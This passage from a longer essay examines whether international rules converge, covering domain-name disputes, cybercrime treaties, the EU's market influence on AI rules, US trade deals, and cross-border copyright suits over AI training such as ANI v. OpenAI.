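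Countries did not need a treaty to settle disputes over domain names. Johnson and Post had asked who should make the rules for names such as those ending in ".com", since companies in different countries can own the same trademark. In 1999 ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names, introduced a dispute procedure that anyone registering a ".com" name accepts by contract. A trademark owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the mark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. If the owner wins, the company that sold the registration transfers or cancels the name after ten business days, unless the registrant goes to court.

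The procedure has handled tens of thousands of disputes. It succeeded partly because it covers only clear abuse, leaving good-faith conflicts between trademark owners to national courts, and partly because the company that registered the domain name can carry out the decision itself. Some national domains, including ".uk" and ".cn", have their own procedures.

The internet scholar Milton Mueller sees domain names as a success for governance by non-state bodies. In *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, Mueller (2006) accused Goldsmith and Wu of "premature triumphalism" about the nation-state. Goldsmith and Wu had emphasised that the US government kept ultimate control over the naming system in 1998 by threatening to sue the engineer who ran it. But Washington gave up that control in 2016, as Mueller recounts in a book he discusses in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*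 (Hendrix, 2025). Each side is partly right, because a private organisation made rules that work worldwide, but it is still subject to Californian courts and protects trademarks that national laws create.

### Rival treaties on cybercrime

In 2000 the "Love Bug", a computer virus from the Philippines, caused billions of dollars in damage around the world. According to Kerr, prosecutors never charged the man who released it, and he could not be extradited, because Philippine law had no crime that fit what he did. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, was meant to close such gaps. Its members must outlaw hacking, computer fraud and child sexual abuse images, among other things, and help each other collect evidence.

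The Convention on Cybercrime had 82 members in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). About 85 percent of states have drawn on the convention when writing their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. But the drafters put racist speech in a separate protocol, largely because of American free-speech law, and the United States never joined that protocol. A later protocol on sharing electronic evidence had 52 signatures by December 2025 but only two ratifications.

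Russia never joined the Budapest Convention and pressed for a UN treaty instead. It wanted the treaty to cover "extremism" and "subversion", but got one about crimes such as hacking and fraud, according to the headline of Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026). The UN adopted the treaty in December 2024. It needs 40 members to take effect, according to UNODC. A Russian official quoted in *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), by the state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, put the number of signatories at 95 in October 2026. The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony, The Record reported.

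Even this narrower treaty still poses a problem for free speech. It lets countries request electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and in some countries those crimes include criticising the government. States can refuse, but human rights groups fear that many will not. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on how far such groups may take part in meetings about the convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, warns that a possible protocol would give Russia another chance to pursue controls on information.

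### Years and countries

The table counts years in the same way as the one for intellectual property.

| Question | First divergence | Common written rule | Years | Countries | What stayed different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sale of Nazi objects online** | 2000 | None | 26 so far | None bound by a shared rule | Illegal in France, protected in the US |
| **Platform liability for speech** | 1996 | None | 30 so far | Four in US trade deals with a rule like Section 230 | Duties after a complaint; political censorship |
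| **Copyright takedown** | 1998 | No global treaty; similar US, EU and Chinese laws by 2006 | 8 for these three | US, China, EU members and several US trade partners | Whether removal needs a court order |
| **Data protection** | 1973 | None worldwide | 53 so far | 172 with a law in 2025 | No general US law; state surveillance |
| **Digital copyright** | No clear split before the 1996 treaties | 2002 | 6 from adoption | More than 110 in each treaty | When people may break digital locks |
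| **Domain names** | Mid-1990s | 1999 | About 5 | Anyone with a ".com" name, in any country | Procedures for some national domains |
| **Hacking and computer fraud** | 1980s | 2004 | About 20 | 82 in the Budapest Convention | Evidence sharing; a rival UN treaty |

Where internet rules converged, they did so about as fast as the rules on software and chips, which took 17 and 11 years respectively, but without trade sanctions like those behind TRIPS, the 1995 trade agreement on intellectual property. However, TRIPS binds more than 160 WTO members, about twice as many as the Budapest Convention. Data protection laws have spread even more widely without a global treaty, though they differ between countries and no international court makes countries enforce them.

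### Three digital models

Bradford, in *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, explains the differences through three models. The American model relies on markets and spreads through technology companies. The Chinese model puts the state in charge and spreads through the networks that Chinese companies build abroad. The EU model starts from individual rights and spreads through regulation. Bradford argued in 2023 that the American model was losing support and that other countries were moving toward the European or Chinese one, so the United States would have to side with Europe or accept China's growing influence.

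The spread of data protection laws supports her account, but other evidence fits it less well. China adopted a European-style data law and an American-style takedown system. In 2024 Congress departed from a hands-off policy by ordering TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, doubts that Europe is winning and expects rivalry between the United States and China to limit convergence to "less important questions". A review titled *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires* calls the idea that the United States will adopt the European model "wishful thinking".

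Huq's forecast matches the record on surveillance more closely, but it understates the agreement on hacking and data protection, which matters a great deal to companies and crime victims. A country's general model is also a poor predictor of any one rule, because the same government can borrow from Europe on privacy, from America on copyright and from neither on speech.

### What converged

Technical and commercial rules have mostly converged, while rules on speech and surveillance have not. Both patterns have exceptions. Nearly every country bans child sexual abuse images, even though such bans restrict expression. Online gambling is commercial, but the United States kept its restrictions after Antigua won a WTO case against them in 2005. Arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year in intellectual property obligations, which was too little to change American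 policy.

Governments' incentives explain more of these cases than their subject matter does. Countries agreed when they wanted to stop the same people, such as hackers, traders in abuse images and people who registered other companies' names. They also accepted many limits on what companies may do. They rarely agreed when a rule would have restrained their own intelligence agencies or overridden a constitutional right. But it is easy to find a pattern in seven overlapping cases, and Kerr's complaint that Goldsmith and Wu chose convenient examples applies here too.

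If the pattern holds for AI, governments are more likely to agree on a machine-readable format for labels than on which labelled videos a platform must remove. They may disagree for longer about liability for a chatbot's false accusations, because it raises the same conflict between reputation and free speech that has divided the United States from Europe and Australia.

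## Can trade and market size pull AI rules together?

The splits over software and chip layouts ended largely because other countries wanted to sell in the American market and the United States used that as leverage. A big market can also spread a rule without any threat. If a company has to obey a strict rule in one large market, following it everywhere may be cheaper than running two versions of its product. Practice would then converge, but the company could reverse course whenever its costs changed. When a government rewrites its law in return for lower tariffs, the law itself converges, but only on matters its trading partner chose to bargain over.

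### When one strict market sets the rule

Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can spread its rules abroad without using international institutions or seeking other countries' cooperation. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, a summary of the article, contrasts this with treaties and sanctions because the pressure comes from the market.

Bradford's argument has five conditions. The market must be too large for companies to give up. Its government needs the expertise and legal powers to enforce rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Strict rules on capital spread less well because investors can move it elsewhere. Finally, companies must find it hard to vary their products or conduct between markets, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

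The EU has about 450 million consumers, who will not move abroad to get better AI products, and it has been willing to write strict rules. AI rules differ most in how easily companies can limit compliance to one market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accordingly treats the cost of making different products for different markets separately from a company's ability to leave the EU market.

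### A test with three numbers

Suppose a company has *M* users in the strict market and *N* users elsewhere, and that following the strict rule costs *c* per user per year. One strict version for everyone costs *c* × (*M* + *N*). Two versions cost *c* × *M* for the users who must have the strict one, plus *F*, the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for everyone else. The term *c* × *M* appears on both sides, so one strict version is cheaper when

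*c* × *N* < *F*

*c* includes lost revenue as well as engineering, and *F* includes the risk of giving a user the wrong version. The table uses invented costs to apply the test to a company with 500 million users outside the strict market.

| Rule | *c* | *c* × *N* | *F* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded label** | $0.001 | $500,000 | $2 million | One version |
| **Visible label** | $0.01 | $5 million | $2 million | Two versions |
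| **Training data licensed per user** | $2 | $1 billion | $150 million | Two versions |

An embedded label costs almost nothing per user once the software exists, so the company marks every file. A visible label is just as easy to add, but some customers dislike it. If one user in a thousand leaves because of it, and each user is worth $10 a year, *c* is already one cent and the company will show the label only where the law requires it. This may be part of why one product can satisfy the laws on embedded labels more easily than the laws on visible ones.

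For training data, the result depends on how copyright owners charge. A royalty for every user makes the strict model expensive to offer abroad. If the owners accept a lump sum for worldwide use, the company has already paid, so *c* falls to zero and a second model would waste money. The company might also avoid the licence by training in a country that permits free copying, since copyright is territorial. The EU tried to prevent this in the preamble to its AI Act, under which providers selling general-purpose models in Europe should respect EU copyright rules wherever they trained them. It is uncertain how far courts would enforce that.

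Schwab and colleagues reviewed the argument over whether AI compliance is divisible. That argument is about the size of *F*, because a second model costs much more than a second set of documents.

A company can also leave the strict market or withhold a product from it. In the licensing example, suppose the company would earn $50 million a year in the strict market after paying for licences there. A separate model costs $150 million, so the company is better off offering nothing there. Bradford's condition that consumers stay where they are does not rule this out, because the company can still choose not to sell to them.

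### What companies did

Companies have withheld AI products from the EU several times. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but not to EU users until July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In June 2024 Apple held back its new AI features from the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Meta went further and refused to license its Llama models that could process images to people and companies based in the EU.

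Most of these disputes concerned privacy or competition law, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. They show that strict rules can lead companies to delay a product instead of offering the same one everywhere. Most of the delays ended within a year.

ChatGPT's suspension in Italy in 2023 had a more mixed result. Italy's privacy regulator objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and the service was unavailable there for about four weeks. OpenAI then gave users everywhere a setting that kept their chats out of training, but only people in Europe got a new form for objecting to the use of their personal data in training. Going by the test, this is probably because a settings switch takes little work to offer worldwide, while individual objections need staff to handle them.

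The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers transparency, copyright and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed it by early August. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did sign the EU's later code on labelling, which fits the idea that companies more readily accept duties that are easy to meet, though one company's choices are weak evidence. It is also hard to tell from a signature what a company does outside Europe. For example, a company that signed the copyright chapter might respect opt-outs in all its training or only in the data for a European model.

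### Copies of the AI Act

EU rules can also spread when governments copy them, which the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* treats as a second route alongside voluntary adoption by companies. Privacy law is the usual example, and critics mainly target its spread. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, complains that governments adopted European privacy rules to keep their access to the EU market, without giving the people affected a say or sufficiently considering local conditions.

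Fewer countries have imitated the AI Act so far. South Korea's AI Basic Act also places extra duties on systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, but its fines are much smaller. Vietnam passed a law with risk categories in December 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill a year earlier and sent it to the lower house.

Other governments considered something like the European model and held back. Canada's AI bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Japan's AI law of May 2025 relies on cooperation and contains no fines for companies, and India's government published guidelines that November instead of proposing a general statute. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

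AI may differ from privacy partly because a country that copies the GDPR can more easily receive personal data from Europe, which helps its exporters. Copying the AI Act brings no such benefit, because a Brazilian company selling AI in Europe must comply with the European act whatever Brazilian law requires.

### American trade deals

American negotiators have also offered rewards. During President Trump's second term, the United States has concluded reciprocal trade agreements with ten partners: Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. It also has looser frameworks with the EU, India, South Korea and Britain. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from a technology industry lobby group, compares their digital clauses.

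All ten agreements forbid discrimination against American digital services, and several have a similar clause for services in general. Argentina, for instance, must not impose "new barriers that provide less favorable treatment to U.S. services suppliers" than its own companies or those of third countries receive. This is close to national treatment in copyright, which also doesn't by itself prevent rules that treat foreign and domestic companies alike. If Indonesia required a visible label on every AI-made video, whoever made the software, an American company would have trouble showing discrimination. It would have a better case if the law covered only services with more than 100 million users and all of those were American.

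CCIA sorts the clauses under headings such as data flows, digital taxes, restrictions on internet content, payments for online news and disclosure of source code. None covers AI authorship, liability or labelling. The heading on news comes closest, because a government that makes chatbots pay publishers might face the same American objections as one that makes search engines pay.

Malaysia accepted more specific duties in October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, it agreed to stop requiring a contribution from American social media and cloud companies. It must also consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then the trade minister, told reporters that this did not mean asking for approval: "It is just consultation" (Malay Mail (2025)). The clause could still make Malaysia hesitate to sign a treaty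 with the EU or China that contained AI rules.

Older American agreements go further on two points. The 2020 agreement with Canada and Mexico bars governments from demanding a program's source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of selling the program. Regulators and courts can still require disclosure for a specific investigation or case. A law requiring every AI company to hand over its code before launch might therefore breach the agreement, but a judge's order in an injury lawsuit probably would not. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code or as an algorithm.

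The same agreement contains the platform immunity rule modelled on Section 230. This rule is the closest an American trade deal comes to AI liability, but it does not protect a company for information the company helped to create. To claim immunity, a chatbot's provider would have to argue that its system's answer came from somebody else.

### Tariffs over fines and taxes

American pressure has been strongest where foreign governments take money from American companies. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would scrap its digital services tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a similar threat against EU countries planning such taxes.

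The dispute with the EU grew in July 2026. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on 21 July that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump to respond to European technology rules, including with trade investigations. Two days later the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act over its search engine and app store. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president punish foreign practices found to be "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

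Section 301 can hurt companies that have nothing to do with the dispute. In an interview for a Chinese business outlet, trade consultant Yan Guangpu points out that European exporters in other industries could end up paying for the regulation of American platforms (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). This gives wine growers and carmakers a reason to lobby against strict technology rules, much as textile exporters once had a reason to support TRIPS.

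So far, however, the complaints have been about competition fines and taxes, and AI authorship and labels have played no visible part in them. Washington is also using the same law for many other purposes. In July it imposed tariffs on more than 60 countries over goods made with forced labour, and in November it proposed more over excess industrial capacity (Jones, 2026, *US proposes Section 301 tariffs on China, EU and dozens of countries*). A government facing several American demands at once has less reason to believe that changing its AI law would spare it from tariffs.

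### The e-commerce agreement

Countries negotiating digital trade rules at the World Trade Organization instead drew up an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which sets common rules on matters such as electronic signatures, paperless customs forms and spam, and bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. That ban has become more valuable since March 2026, when a broader WTO moratorium on such duties lapsed, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*.

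Sixty-seven WTO members, including China and the EU, plan to apply the agreement among themselves, but the United States is not one of them. Kanth reports that it pulled out partly over the exceptions for security and personal data, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017. The Biden administration had already gotten the provisions on source code and cross-border data flows removed from the draft.

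The text in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) has no rule on AI authorship, the liability of AI providers or AI labels. Three provisions come near these subjects:

- Governments must try to ensure that commercial messages are "clearly identifiable as such" and disclose who sent them. This tells people that a message is advertising, but not that a machine wrote it.
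- Governments must prohibit deceptive commercial practices that harm consumers. A hotel that advertised an AI-made beach it did not have would fall under this duty. A truthful advertisement with AI-made guests would not need a label.
- Governments generally may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because someone made it electronically, and a footnote includes contracts made through an "automated message system". This would probably not have helped the chatbot user in Hangzhou, who lost for a different reason, the AI system's lack of legal capacity.

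The agreement takes effect once WTO members have deposited 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member state, so 18 others would be enough. That may take a while, since Switzerland's public consultation runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026) in *WTO*.

The e-commerce deal's legal status is also in dispute. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which its supporters have not obtained. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate in July in which the United States insisted that the deal was not a WTO agreement. Pakistan had no problem with the substance but objected to the use of WTO staff and procedures without the other members' agreement. In the meantime, the participants have arranged their own dispute system, with arbitrators to hear appeals.

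### Why the EU loosened its AI rules

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act may look like convergence on weaker rules under American pressure. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems built into products. The original act required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must only support that knowledge. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature meant only for convenience does not make a system high-risk.

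The European Union says in the preamble to the amending law that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities and testing arrangements. The changes were supposed to ease that burden without reducing the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

This account explains the delay convincingly, since companies can hardly follow standards that do not exist. In a July 2025 letter, more than forty European businesses, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, had also called for a two-year pause. But a government would not admit in a law's preamble that it had given in to a foreign government. A month after the letter, the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission proposed the amendments that November.

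The content of the changes fits domestic pressure better than American pressure. High-risk rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the companies that Washington defends most loudly are large platforms and model developers. The EU left the duties for general-purpose models in place. It also fined Google on 23 July, the day before it published the amended AI Act, which makes it less likely that the changes were meant to appease Trump. One part of the act became stricter. It now bans AI systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

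A delay brings the EU closer to the United States for a while, since companies have fewer duties until the new dates. If the high-risk rules then apply as planned, the gap will open again. A second postponement or a repeal would be much better evidence than this delay that competition is weakening European rules. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in 2025 is somewhat better evidence because it was permanent, though opposition within Europe is also a plausible explanation.

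### The prospects for another TRIPS

TRIPS depended on exporters who knew what rule they wanted, a large package of trade benefits, and a dispute system that a losing government could not easily block. American negotiators can still make such bargains. Cassidy Levy Kent's *The US–Malaysia Agreement* notes that Malaysia must fully implement eight intellectual property agreements and ratify five new ones within two years. The US government could add a common AI rule to a similar list if it wanted one.

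It is not obvious which rule the United States would choose. American exporters have no common demand on training or authorship. On liability, AI companies mostly want fewer claims against them, while US state attorneys general are bringing more. The demands that American companies share are mainly that governments not impose special taxes, discriminate against them or force them to disclose code. Agreements based on these demands can remove some national rules, but they leave each country to decide what its remaining rules require.

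The benefits on offer are also less secure than they were in 1995. Most of the new American agreements expressly leave both sides free to impose extra tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security. If a partner breaks its promises, the United States need only seek consultations "when practicable" before acting under its own law, and no independent panel rules on the dispute. The agreement with Bangladesh adds that the United States "may reimpose the applicable reciprocal tariff rate" from an order of April 2025, although the Supreme Court has since struck down the tariffs in that order.

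This weakens the incentive to accept an expensive rule. Suppose high US tariffs would cost a country $200 million a year. If signing an agreement removed a 60 percent chance of those tariffs, signing would be worth $120 million a year. If signing only lowered the chance from 60 to 50 percent, because the United States might impose the tariffs for some other reason, it would be worth $20 million a year. The country would still accept a rule that cost $9 million, such as the chip law in the earlier example, but not one that cost $30 million.

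Another TRIPS is therefore unlikely while American trade policy works this way. The e-commerce agreement has a better-designed dispute system and gives developing countries up to seven years to comply with provisions they find difficult, but it offers no comparable market access to persuade reluctant governments. Its members must review it within two years after it takes effect, and they may raise new subjects. A common format for embedded labels would be a reasonable candidate, because China, the EU and South Korea all take part in the agreement and already have labelling laws. The format would not bind the United States, but American companies that sell in those markets might adopt it anyway.

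## Do lawsuits carry rules across borders?

A copyright owner can bring a lawsuit without waiting for governments to sign a trade agreement. A court's ruling binds people only within its territory, but a lawsuit can still affect other countries. Foreign judges may adopt the court's reasoning, or a court that several countries share may set one rule for all of them. The parties may also settle on terms that apply worldwide, and a judge may claim jurisdiction over what a company did abroad.

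### What judges take from foreign rulings

The news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI in Delhi is a good test of whether judges borrow from courts in other countries, because both sides cited foreign cases. In the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026), Justice Amit Bansal wrote that courts often turn to foreign judgments in "uncharted areas", but must remember that those judgments may rest on quite different statutes.

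ANI relied on *GEMA*, the Munich ruling on song lyrics, and on two New York rulings in favour of news publishers. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) reports that the court did not follow any of them because their facts differed. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, ANI did not get substantial copies of its articles even with prompts designed to extract them, whereas ordinary requests had been enough in *GEMA*.

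Bansal made more use of two Californian rulings that had favoured AI companies. He took from *Bartz v. Anthropic* the distinction between lawfully obtained and pirated copies, and a passage, quoted in Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), calling training "quintessentially transformative". But American fair use can cover any purpose, whereas India's fair dealing exception covers only listed ones. Bansal therefore had to hold provisionally that training a commercial model could count as "private or personal use, including research" to reach a similar result.

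His use of *Kadrey v. Meta* is less convincing. He quoted its finding that experts could get Meta's Llama models to repeat only tiny amounts of the authors' books, but that finding concerned Llama, and OpenAI's own models had repeated much more of the works at issue in Munich. The judgment also attributed the passage to *Bartz* until the court corrected it three days later. None of this changed the result, because ANI's examples were articles from August and September 2024, and OpenAI had finished training the models in question by April 2024. ChatGPT had probably fetched the articles from the web.

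So the foreign rulings may have had little influence on the outcome, even though the court discussed them at length. As more AI judgments appear, a judge can more easily find one that supports a conclusion domestic law already favours. A court changing its approach after reading a foreign ruling would be better evidence of influence.

The appeals from London and Munich could produce such evidence. The two courts disagreed about when a model contains copies. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith could not have considered the Munich judgment, which came a week after hers, but appeal judges can read both. In the EU's Gemini case, Szpunar, the adviser to the EU's top court, did cite American trial rulings. Schrepel lists them among the sources for Szpunar's statements about markets, alongside newspaper articles and company blogs, so Szpunar was using at least some of them as evidence about commerce.

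### One court for twenty-seven countries

Within the EU, a lawsuit in one country can lead to an interpretation of EU law that courts in all 27 member states must follow in later cases. A national court that is unsure what an EU law means can pause its case and send questions to the Court of Justice, a step called a preliminary reference. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must generally do so. The parties, the European Commission and the member states can submit arguments, and in important cases an advocate general gives an opinion. The Court of Justice then interprets the law, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts and decides the case.

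The Budapest Regional Court used this procedure in Like Company's suit against Google over Gemini, a dispute about an article on dolphins. It sent four questions, two about the chatbot's answers and two about training. Several governments took part in the hearing, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google. The ruling could settle what chatbots may do with news across the EU.

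The procedure depends heavily on which case reaches the Court of Justice first. The Court does not answer hypothetical questions, so if it agrees with Szpunar that the two questions about training are hypothetical here, European developers will have to wait for another reference. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, urged caution, calling the reference "factually murky" and warning that its effects could be far-reaching. If the Court misunderstands how a chatbot works, its mistake could affect 27 countries rather than the single case a trial judge decides.

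A preliminary reference also doesn't promote agreement beyond the EU. A German appeals court could ask the Court of Justice whether a model's weights contain copies, but since Brexit a British court cannot. If the Court of Justice adopted the Munich view while British judges kept to the London one, the EU would become more uniform but its split with Britain would harden.

### What a settlement can spread

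After Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic had no fair use defence for its library of pirated books, the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. It covers about 482,000 books and pays roughly $3,000 for each before lawyers' fees. Authors and publishers often share that payment. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. In return, the copyright owners gave up claims over the company's past conduct. They did not license future training or give up claims over what Claude produces.

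Foreign authors could take part, but only if their books met the same conditions as American ones. Among other things, a book had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Under American law, even foreign owners need timely registration to claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums awarded without proof of loss. A French novelist with an American publisher probably qualified, but one whose book had appeared only in France probably did not, even if Anthropic had downloaded it from the same pirate site.

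The settlement is unlikely to set a price in other countries, because it depended on the threat of American damages. These start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. Most countries award much less, as the Guangzhou court did over the Ultraman pictures. The lesson about piracy may have more effect abroad, since a company that buys its books or otherwise collects them lawfully will probably use the same collection for every market.

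Licences can extend payment to more countries, because a copyright owner can license a work worldwide in one contract. Suppose a publisher has an even chance of winning €10 million from an AI company in Germany and no claim anywhere else. The company should be willing to pay up to €5 million, plus the legal costs it saves, to avoid the suit. The publisher gives up little by including every other country in the licence. The company then pays for permission in Singapore, where it needed none, because of the risk in Germany.

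A company may sign a licence with a publisher to get fresh news or a well-organised archive, or to avoid a lawsuit, without believing that the law requires it to pay. OpenAI's licences with the *Financial Times*, the Associated Press and the magazine publisher Condé Nast therefore don't show that it acknowledged their copyright, although ANI told the Delhi court that they did.

ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024. The court reasoned that because ANI could name a price, it could be compensated with money later and did not need an immediate injunction. According to Intepat, the court also observed that developing a language model would be economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. Deals with famous publishers may therefore spread worldwide while smaller publishers, like most of those in Delhi, receive nothing.

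### Why the place of training matters

Copyright is territorial and training involves making copies, so owners in a strict country may have no claim if the company trained its model in a lenient one. This is why Getty dropped its training claim in London. LexBlog reports that the British government decided in March 2026 not to change copyright law for AI systems developed abroad, because the appeal in that case was pending and American and EU law might soon become clearer.

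In Delhi, the place of training raised two issues. The first was whether the court could hear the case, and Bansal readily concluded that it could. ANI has its main office in Delhi, OpenAI sells subscriptions there, and ChatGPT had given the disputed answers to users in India. OpenAI pointed out that its terms of use send disputes to courts in San Francisco, but ANI replied that its copyright claim did not depend on a contract between OpenAI and its users.

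The harder issue was whether Indian copyright law applied to training on American servers, and the two independent lawyers the court appointed to assist it disagreed. Arul George Scaria cited Getty's experience and agreed with OpenAI that accessing data from India was not enough for Indian law to apply. Adarsh Ramanujan argued that the court should look at the whole process, which began with the transmission of ANI's articles from India.

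Bansal sided with Ramanujan. He accepted that the Copyright Act has no force outside India, but called storage on the American servers "a terminal step in the chain of events" that began in India. Otherwise, he reasoned, companies could escape Indian law by moving the last step abroad. He also declined to separate the training from ChatGPT's answers, which reach users in India.

Both arguments have weaknesses. Almost every large model is trained on websites worldwide, so if access from a country is enough, a developer might have to obey nearly every country's copyright law. Johnson and Post made the same objection to national regulation of websites in 1996. The link to ChatGPT's answers is also weak, because Bansal found that the answers before him probably did not infringe copyright. He drew on an earlier case against the messaging service Telegram, but in that case users in India were sharing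 the pirated material.

His finding is provisional, and AZB & Partners think the court could still decide at trial that Indian law does not cover every part of training abroad. OpenAI won the first round but has appealed against the finding because it could expose AI companies worldwide to suits from Indian publishers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's argument that merely accessing content does not infringe copyright. The court scheduled a hearing for 5 December 2026.

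In a part of his opinion that he called hypothetical, Szpunar also considered whether EU copyright law can protect owners against training outside the EU. He was more definite about live retrieval, concluding that the press publishers' right can cover Gemini's use of Hungarian articles without breaching the principle of territoriality.

The EU's AI Act instead attaches a duty to the sale of the model, a little like requiring seat belts in every car sold in Europe, wherever it was built. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. The Commission can fine a company that has no adequate policy, but the fine does not compensate a novelist whose opt-out the company ignored. The preamble mentions training abroad, but the binding article does not, and a preamble can help judges interpret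 a duty but cannot create one.

### A model that crosses two borders

Suppose a company trains a chatbot in Japan on lyrics by a German songwriter, runs it on servers in the United States, and sells subscriptions in Germany. The table applies the ordinary rule that each country's law governs what happens within its borders.

| Step | Law most likely to apply | Songwriter's position |
|---|---|---|
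| **Copying the lyrics for training** | Japanese | Probably no claim, unless the company meant the model to reproduce the lyrics or the use harmed her unreasonably |
| **Keeping the model on a server** | American | Uncertain, because it depends on whether the weights contain copies and whether fair use covers them |
| **Showing the lyrics to a user in Berlin** | German | A strong claim, if the Munich court's reasoning in *GEMA* survives |

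The songwriter can therefore probably stop the chatbot from printing her lyrics in Germany, but she probably can't stop the company from training on them in Japan. If the company let Germans download the model, she could also argue that each download copied her lyrics in Germany. The Munich court's view would support her, but under the London court's view she would have to show that the weights store her lyrics.

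An Indian songwriter could also try Bansal's theory if the company had collected her lyrics from India, which would add Indian law to the first row of the table. The AI Act would apply to the sale in Germany, so the Commission could ask whether the company had respected opt-outs when it trained its model in Japan.

The company can respond to a German ruling by filtering lyrics only for users in Germany, much as Yahoo could have hidden Nazi objects only from French visitors. But one filter for everyone is simpler, and few customers outside Germany would cancel because a chatbot would not reproduce song lyrics. Rulings on output are therefore more likely to change a product worldwide than rulings on training, and the company cannot avoid them by moving its servers.

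### Moving the servers and collecting the money

A company can move its training abroad much more easily than its customers. If licences at home would cost it $300 million and training abroad would add $50 million, it has good reason to train abroad. Authors at home then receive nothing, and their country loses the data centre. This gives governments a reason to loosen their rules before companies leave. Copyright laws could become more alike as a result, but only by spreading the most lenient rule.

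Little evidence suggests that copyright alone has driven companies to move AI training abroad. Leading American companies trained their models at home for years without knowing whether fair use covered it. Chips, electricity and staff probably mattered more to them. Copyright could still be the deciding factor for a company choosing between two places that both have enough electricity and computing power.

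A claimant who wins in court may still not be paid if the company's money is in another country. EU members generally enforce each other's judgments, so a Munich ruling can generally be enforced against a subsidiary in Dublin. No comparable system covers the world. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to make civil judgments easier to enforce abroad, but it excludes intellectual property, defamation and privacy, the subjects of many AI suits. American courts often enforce foreign awards of money, apart from many libel awards, but they are generally less willing to enforce orders that require a company to do or stop doing something.

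Courts in two countries can also make incompatible demands. When ANI wanted its material removed from ChatGPT's training data, OpenAI replied that American law required it to preserve the data while other lawsuits continued, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI disputes Indian court's demand to erase ChatGPT data*. An Indian judge has little practical power over a server in the United States but could more easily restrict what ChatGPT shows users in India, because OpenAI would risk losing its Indian subscriptions if it refused.

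## Can technical standards make different laws work alike?

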